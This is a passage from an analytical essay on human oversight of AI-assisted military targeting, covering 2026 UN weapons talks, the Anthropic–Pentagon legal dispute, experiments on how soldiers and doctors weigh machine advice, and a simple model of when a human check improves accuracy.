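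Drafts that the CCW's expert group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "control" strengthens the demand, but "context-appropriate" leaves open much the same question as "appropriate" does in the Directive. The drafts concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so states could still disagree about whether four minutes with a score on a screen counts as intervention.

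The CCW's review conference of November 2026 did not settle the wording. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, states agreed on a compromise.

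The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and says a binding treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

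The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its proposed ban on targeting people comes closest to Asaro's argument, but it would apply to the white van case only if states decided that the major's approval was too cursory to count as a human decision.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the CCW's members debated a treaty, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set limits through its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use any technology it buys for every lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.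 On 27 February 2026, after talks had failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic says it limits the use of AI in weapons because the technology is not yet reliable enough to use safely in them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This reason might no longer apply if the models improve, whereas Asaro would object even to a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon. The company says it opposes surveillance because it violates fundamental rights.

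The Pentagon's side argues that a company's restrictions could make a model stop working in the middle of an operation. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. The think tank considers a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology a risk, even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Both sides can therefore claim to be keeping decisions with people, but they disagree about whether a company may refuse to supply technology for uses that accountable officials consider lawful.

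Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far split over them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found Claude "no riskier" than any other opaque AI model.

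On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But the court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These rulings concern procurement, speech and fair procedure, and do not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

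Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could apply to any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work.

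A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have saved the baker either, since the major approved the strike. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in March to support its bombing campaign in Iran. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms might cover some software like the major's. The two limits at the centre of the court cases would let a model nominate any number of targets, provided that somebody approved each one.

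## Whether soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little

An officer's approval of a machine's recommendation is a useful safeguard only if she trusts the machine neither too much (automation bias) nor too little (algorithm aversion). Writers on military AI have warned of both, but until recently they had to rely mostly on studies of pilots, doctors and students. A few researchers have now run experiments on soldiers, but their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

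### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment gave a military task to civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail:

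1. They did five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They did ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hidden.
3. After their first answer, they usually got advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.
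4. They kept their answer or changed it. In about one round in nine they got no advice and had no chance to change.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

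Changing an answer is not in itself a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. People who do that badly have good reason to defer to an algorithm described as extensively tested, so even a 25 per cent rate of changing answers could be too low. But the advice was right only about half the time, however the researchers described it, so participants could not match their trust to both the description and the actual accuracy.

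The paper's appendix has better evidence for the theory, because it separates changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, which suggests better judgement about when to listen. However, few people were at the top of the scale, which ran from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right. The 16 per cent is therefore a statistical model's estimate for a kind of person who was rare in the sample.

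### Following wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 finished the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

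| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how readily both groups followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the rounds in the first row, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The third row comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. In that model, the cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, but they followed about one wrong recommendation in 12, compared with one in 26 by the first measure. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets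 and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, so they do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice in a model that controlled for group. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group should have done better too. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the kind of curve that Horowitz and Kahn found.

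Other differences between the groups could matter as much as training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, perhaps because future officers take more care over a military task than people filling in a survey. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Even if training explains the gap, most soldiers have had less of it. Horowitz told the news site Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

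More encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as unfinished (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was human or a machine. Comparable civilians hardly distinguished between tested and unfinished advisers. Adjusting to a system's test record is a large part of calibrated trust, although the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other.

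### Rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. They call these rejections "algorithm aversion" and count them in about 45 per cent of rounds for each group. This figure probably includes many rounds in which people agreed with the AI from the start.

The reason is that they define following advice as changing an answer to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and the AI then gives the same answer. She has nothing to change, so if the researchers code her as not having followed the advice, her agreement with the AI is counted as aversion.

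The paper seems to count every easier round in which cadets got AI advice, although its text describes selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which comes to about 519 rounds, and the paper counts 516. If the AI was right in half of those 516, the cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. That rate is hard to believe, because the cadets could usually identify the aircraft themselves.

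If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 rounds, which leaves about 30 real rejections. If their first answers were right 85 per cent of the time, only about ten are left. These are rough inferences, because Kahn and colleagues do not report how often participants already agreed with the AI, even in the supplement. They do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The near-identical figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are little evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to machines.

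An Israeli study provides stronger evidence of reluctance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes two experiments using a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them than when human analysts did. The difference was largest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

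In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the information behind each recommendation (three pieces of source data per strike, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post). In what appears to be a summary of the same study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers write that more detailed information eliminated the gap. They found no automation bias, but call their work "a single study with clear limitations".

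If people follow machine advice less often than human advice, that does not by itself show that they trust the machine too little. Suppose officers review a set of proposed strikes, half of which are justified. They approve 70 per cent of the set when an analyst recommends the strikes and 60 per cent when software does. They are more reluctant to follow the software, but they approve too many strikes in both cases. To find out whether the extra refusals were mistakes, researchers would need to know which strikes were justified and whether the software was at least as accurate as the analysts.

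An officer can also reasonably be more cautious when many civilians might die, because a worse mistake calls for more certainty. This would normally make her stricter with both analysts and software, but her strictness could still increase more for software if she thinks it is worse at judging who is near the target. If she is wrong about that, the extra caution would come from a mistaken belief about accuracy, which a good test record might correct.

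The effect of the added information is equally hard to judge. The abstract describes it as promoting "more thoughtful evaluations", and an officer who can see the sources has a better chance of noticing a bad one. But a convincing explanation could also persuade her to approve a strike she would otherwise have rightly refused. Another commenter on Schneier's post points out that an analyst who sees some of the inputs cannot tell which others the system has withheld. A fair test would measure whether explanations raise approval of justified strikes more than of unjustified ones.

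The same reader also reports that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, changing who approves strikes could change how many are approved, even if the software stays the same.

### Ignoring the advice

Soldiers may also ignore the machine entirely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. Each clip showed a stranger holding a weapon, camera or phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after a positive identification of hostile intent.

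Some clips had on-screen boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were deliberately wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets chose correctly.

In the first set of clips, the cadets were much more likely to choose correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that cadets watching the clearer footage were right about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and only 29 per cent of the time with the camera, so they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. A correct label could have helped a lot here, but there is no sign that it did. In the second set, cadets were right so often that a label could not have helped much.

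A result this small can't rule out a modest effect. For the clearer footage in the first set, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have shifted a 50–50 choice to roughly 60–40 in either direction.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. They had told the cadets beforehand that labels could be wrong, so some cadets may have decided to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. A third possibility is that the labels were not useful for the decision, because they named objects while the orders required cadets to judge intent. The cadets knew from the briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a label reading "rifle" would not have been enough to decide whether to shoot.

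### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys are less direct evidence of how officers behave, but they can show what officers care about. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. He randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died.

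Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 when they were highest. Whether an ally or an adversary also had the technology made no clear difference.

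These officers were neither uncritical nor generally hostile, since most of their average ratings are above the midpoint. Lushenko defines trust in terms of expecting a technology to perform reliably, but the officers seem to have rated something broader. A technology that kills 1,000 civilians in every operation could be perfectly predictable. Their low ratings probably reflect both disapproval of the results and doubts that the technology would work.

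The survey doesn't show whether the same officers would follow good advice or catch bad advice. One comment comes close to aversion in the strict sense: "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The same officer added that they had to balance this against the reality that AI was a big part of the future.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks, including their stakes, explain much of the apparent conflict. In the aircraft task, participants chose between two labels for a picture. In the Israeli experiments, accepting the advice meant approving a strike that might kill civilians, and refusing meant doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. Officers may therefore resist a machine that recommends attacking but readily accept one that recommends holding fire. An experiment in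 which the machine only proposes strikes would not show whether officers readily accept advice to hold fire.

The studies also differed in what people knew about the machine's reliability. The West Point cadets listened more to an adviser with a good test record, and the Australian cadets ignored labels after a warning that they could be wrong. These results are consistent, since both groups may have been responding to what the researchers told them. Neither group had much chance to learn from experience. Participants in the aircraft task got feedback only during practice, so they could not lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, as people did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

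Whether the person can check the claim probably matters most. The Australians could see the camera, and the West Point analysis used only the rounds in which the visible features settled the answer. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. That is a sensible way to identify clear mistakes, but target selection is often more like the harder rounds, because an officer cannot see from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The West Point figures may therefore understate how often officers would follow wrong advice about a person's identity.

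How often a system is wrong can also affect how carefully people check its advice. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly buy a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully than a cadet who has seen five.

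Participants in the experiments were under time pressure only briefly. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, and the whole West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. None of them faced the fatigue of a long shift, a backlog of targets or a commander pressing them to work faster. In Gaza, one Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), though the Israeli military disputes the investigation that published his account. The Israeli experiments and the officer's account could both be accurate, because personnel who are sceptical of a machine in a study may approve its recommendations quickly when their unit expects them to.

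None of these experiments tested the other half of automation bias, in which people overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. In the aircraft task, participants who got no advice had no chance to reconsider, so the researchers could not see whether getting no advice reassured them. The Australian clips without labels come closest, but each one already showed the gunner a single suspicious person. A fair test would hide an ambulance among 40 vehicles, have the software flag nothing, and count how many officers still found it.

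The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that soldiers blindly follow machines, at least when soldiers can check the advice and have been told about its limits. The evidence that soldiers are too sceptical is also weak, because the West Point count of aversion is doubtful and the Israeli gap does not show which refusals were mistakes.

### What would settle the question

A decisive study would follow working targeting staffs for months, because habits of checking can change with experience. It would have several requirements, some of which the aircraft experiments already met:

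- Investigators must find out whether each recommendation was right. A separate team could spend days on a random sample of cases, including strikes that officers refused. Armed forces have much less reason to investigate those, and without them nobody can count how often officers reject good advice.
- In some cases, officers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Researchers could then separate an officer who agreed with the software from one who gave way to it.
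- As in those experiments, the researchers should assign at random whether identical advice appears under the name of an analyst or of the software, and vary the time available. They should also vary a stated error rate, where the aircraft experiments gave only a general description of the adviser's testing.
- The sample should include people and objects that the software failed to flag, as well as recommendations to hold fire.
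- Wrong advice should be about as rare as it is in normal use.

The last requirement makes the study large. Researchers would need about 175 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a group that follows 8 per cent of wrong advice and one that follows 18 per cent. If the software is wrong one time in 20, each group would have to review about 3,500 recommendations, and more if a few officers did most of the reviewing.

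Researchers could plant wrong machine recommendations in a long exercise, where officers would be tired and busy but would know that nobody could die. Doing this in a real war would risk lives, but researchers could audit wartime decisions afterwards. Those decisions have real stakes, though the truth about a target often remains uncertain. Using both methods with the same staff would show whether their behaviour in exercises predicts what they do in war. Researchers would need an armed force to give them access to its people and records and to accept that the results might show how many of its strikes were mistakes.

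## When a human check improves on the machine's answer

Whether officers' approval improves decisions depends on how often the machine is right, as well as on how often the officers follow wrong advice and reject right advice. An officer who improves decisions made with poor software can worsen those made with good software.

### Mistakes corrected and mistakes added

Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. The machine gives the right answer with probability *a*. A reviewer accepts its right answers with probability *c* and rejects its wrong answers with probability *r*. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so the final answer can be right in two ways:

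- The machine is right and the reviewer accepts its answer. The probability of this is *ac*.
- The machine is wrong and the reviewer rejects its answer. The probability of this is (1 − *a*)*r*.

Their joint accuracy is therefore *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*. It beats the machine's own accuracy only if the mistakes she corrects, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber the right answers she spoils, *a*(1 − *c*). Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) gives the condition:

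*r*/(1 − *c*) > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that the machine is right.

If a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of right answers and rejects 40 per cent of wrong ones, the left side is 8.

| Machine's accuracy | Odds that it is right | Mistakes corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Joint accuracy |
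|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12 | 3.5 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5% |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better machine she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she might wrongly change. Her check stops improving accuracy when the machine's own accuracy passes about 89 per cent. An army that upgrades from the first machine to the second with her still checking gains 11 points of accuracy, but it would gain slightly more by accepting all of the second machine's answers.

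A reviewer who does better than chance can therefore still lower accuracy. For example, an officer who is twice as likely to reject a wrong nomination as a right one lowers accuracy once the machine is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its mistakes improves accuracy only if she rejects fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers.

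The calculation assumes the reviewer's habits stay fixed, but people probably adjust them to the machine. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their results with the best possible use of the aid. People consistently fell short of that standard, and the researchers concluded that operators use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

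Tasks with more than two possible answers are also harder for the reviewer. If she correctly rejects the label "frigate", she still has to work out which of ten other types of ship she is looking at, so *r* should include only the rejections that lead to the right answer.

### When a wrongful strike is worse than a missed one

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but how sure an officer must be before following advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a correct strike counts as 1 and a wrongful one as −19, the machine's confidence score must be above 95 per cent before the officer follows its advice to strike, and at least 95 of every 100 nominations with such scores must be right.

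If a wrongful strike counts 19 times as much as a correct one, the reviewer who lowered the second machine's accuracy now improves the result. Without her, 100 nominations lead to 90 correct strikes and 10 wrongful ones, for a total of 90 − 190 = −100. With her, they lead to 85.5 correct strikes and 6 wrongful ones, for a total of −28.5. Both totals are below zero, so the army would do better to attack none of the targets. Her review raises the share of strikes that are right from 90 per cent to 93.4 per cent, which is still below the 95 per cent needed to break even. Her approvals would reach that level if about 92.3 per cent of the machine's nominations were right.

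If a wrongful strike is *k* times as bad as a correct one is good, the condition for a useful reviewer becomes *r*/(1 − *c*) > *a*/[*k*(1 − *a*)]. With *k* at 19 and the machine correct 90 per cent of the time, the right side is only 0.47. Even a reviewer who rejected nominations by tossing a coin would meet this condition, because she would stop some wrongful strikes. An army that reports that human review has reduced the harm from its strikes may therefore have met only a very low standard.

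In missile defence, by contrast, failing to fire is the worse error. If letting a missile through is 19 times as bad as firing at nothing, a reviewer improves on a machine whose alarms are right 90 per cent of the time only if she is more than 171 times as likely to reject a false alarm as a real one. A crew with 30 seconds to decide is unlikely to tell them apart that reliably.

### What the experiments found

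Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, machines and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from very different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

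The average combines tasks with very different results. The combination of human and machine did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between set options (−0.27), but did better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

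Relative skill mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 when the person was better alone and lost 0.54 when the machine was. This is clear in one of the experiments, which used the same set-up for several tasks, with a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the machine. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the machine. The odds to beat were about 2.7 in both tasks, so the difference came from the people checking the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

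If this holds for targeting, human review will help most where officers still outperform the software, and may do harm where armies have the strongest evidence for the software. But comparing the officer and software together with "the better of the two" is right only if the army could lawfully and sensibly use either one alone. If an officer has to decide in any case, the right comparison is with the officer working without the software, and in these experiments the software usually helped.

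Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Better software has therefore not removed the problem, at least in the experiments published so far.

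AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The loss also shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments, though it remains statistically significant.

The update adds little support for the idea that human-AI combinations gain on tasks that involve creating something. AI alone beat people by a wide margin at deciding and roughly matched them at creating, and working with AI improved people's performance most where the AI was stronger. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which used a stricter comparison. A newer finding is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis couldn't test this well because it had only three experiments of that kind. The evidence is still exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may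 differ from the others in many ways.

### Doctors who rejected good advice

Published averages rarely show how often reviewers accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the full counts for seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. Some of the machines were real and others were simulated. The table below covers four of the studies, and its last four columns follow from those counts.

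| Study | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together | Right advice accepted (*c*) | Wrong advice rejected (*r*) | *r*/(1 − *c*) | *a*/(1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Bowel videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

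The doctors watching the bowel videos closely resembled the invented reviewer whose figures were 95 and 40 per cent. They improved on a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time, but the same habits would have slightly worsened the results of a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. Doctors and machine together did better than either alone in only three of the seven studies. In those three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the machine, which was more accurate in the other four.

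Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but the problem appears to be different. In all four of the unsuccessful studies, doctors got far more answers wrong by ignoring the machine when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. In the knee study, radiologists who were wrong at first kept their answer 84 per cent of the time when the machine was right, while those who were right at first switched to the machine's wrong answer only 9 per cent of the time.

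Other radiologists have made a similar mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests this may happen because the person responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving everything feels wrong. An officer who must sign for each strike would probably feel this strongly.

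### Mammograms and colonoscopies

The largest medical trial divided the work between software and radiologists. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software's help in spotting tumours.

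*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which favour the AI group. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

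This is strong evidence that software can help experts and save them time. It does not show that the radiologists improved on the software, because no group of women was assessed by the software alone.

A single figure for accuracy can also mislead. Only about 8 women in 1,000 screened had cancer, so a program that cleared everybody would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time and found no cancers. Software that looks for a few launchers among thousands of trucks has the same problem, so an army should work out the formula separately for the vehicles the software flags and those it clears. The harm from a false alarm also differs. The radiologists recalled roughly 15 healthy women for every 6 with cancer, which is tolerable when the next step is another test but would be unacceptable if it were a missile strike.

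A human check can also get worse with time. In 2025 Polish researchers reported on 19 doctors who had begun using AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

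The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Other evidence points the opposite way. An editorial on a later study of colonoscopy, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings a reassuring signal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, still describes the evidence on skill as scarce.

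Even a modest loss of skill could make a reviewer do more harm than good. Suppose the software is right 87 per cent of the time and an officer accepts 95 per cent of its right answers. If she catches 40 per cent of its mistakes, their joint accuracy is 87.9 per cent. If lack of practice reduces that 40 per cent to 30, joint accuracy falls to 86.6 per cent, which is worse than the software alone. Her moral skills might also fade without practice, as Vallor fears.

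### The collision over Überlingen

Civil aviation has a rule that pilots should follow one particular machine over a human controller. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft by their radio replies and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute:

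1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of another aircraft nearby.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.
3. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
4. The controller repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would normally have alerted him sooner. He also did not know what advisories TCAS had given either crew.

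The rules at the time were unclear about which instruction took priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization specified that a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller says the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

This rule makes sense because the person's information is worse than the machine's. The two TCAS units exchange data directly and send the aircraft in opposite directions. A pilot who overrides one unit also defeats the other, because the second crew is descending in the expectation that the first aircraft will climb. Nobody has time to find out who is right. But TCAS relies on each aircraft to report its altitude correctly, which an enemy pilot would have no reason to do.

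Pilots can also follow a machine too readily even when they can check its advice. In a 1992 simulator experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had some crews respond to an engine fire using an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. Three-quarters of these crews shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, so the pilots had the information to overrule it.

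### Showing confidence and reasons

People have proposed several ways to make reviewers better at telling good advice from bad. Judging these methods by how much people rely on the machine afterwards can be misleading. A change that makes an officer approve more nominations of every kind raises *c* but lowers *r*. Schoeffer (2025) argues for keeping reliance and decision quality separate for a similar reason. To improve accuracy, a method has to increase the number of mistakes corrected by more than it increases the number of correct answers spoiled.

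The simplest proposal is for the machine to report its confidence in each answer, which could in principle help a great deal. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases overall, with 98 per cent accuracy in the 60 where it reports high confidence and 78 per cent in the other 40. Suppose also that the reviewer keeps 95 per cent of its correct answers and corrects 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If she checks every case, joint accuracy is 89.5 per cent. If she checks only the 40 uncertain cases, it rises to 92 per cent, with less than half the work.

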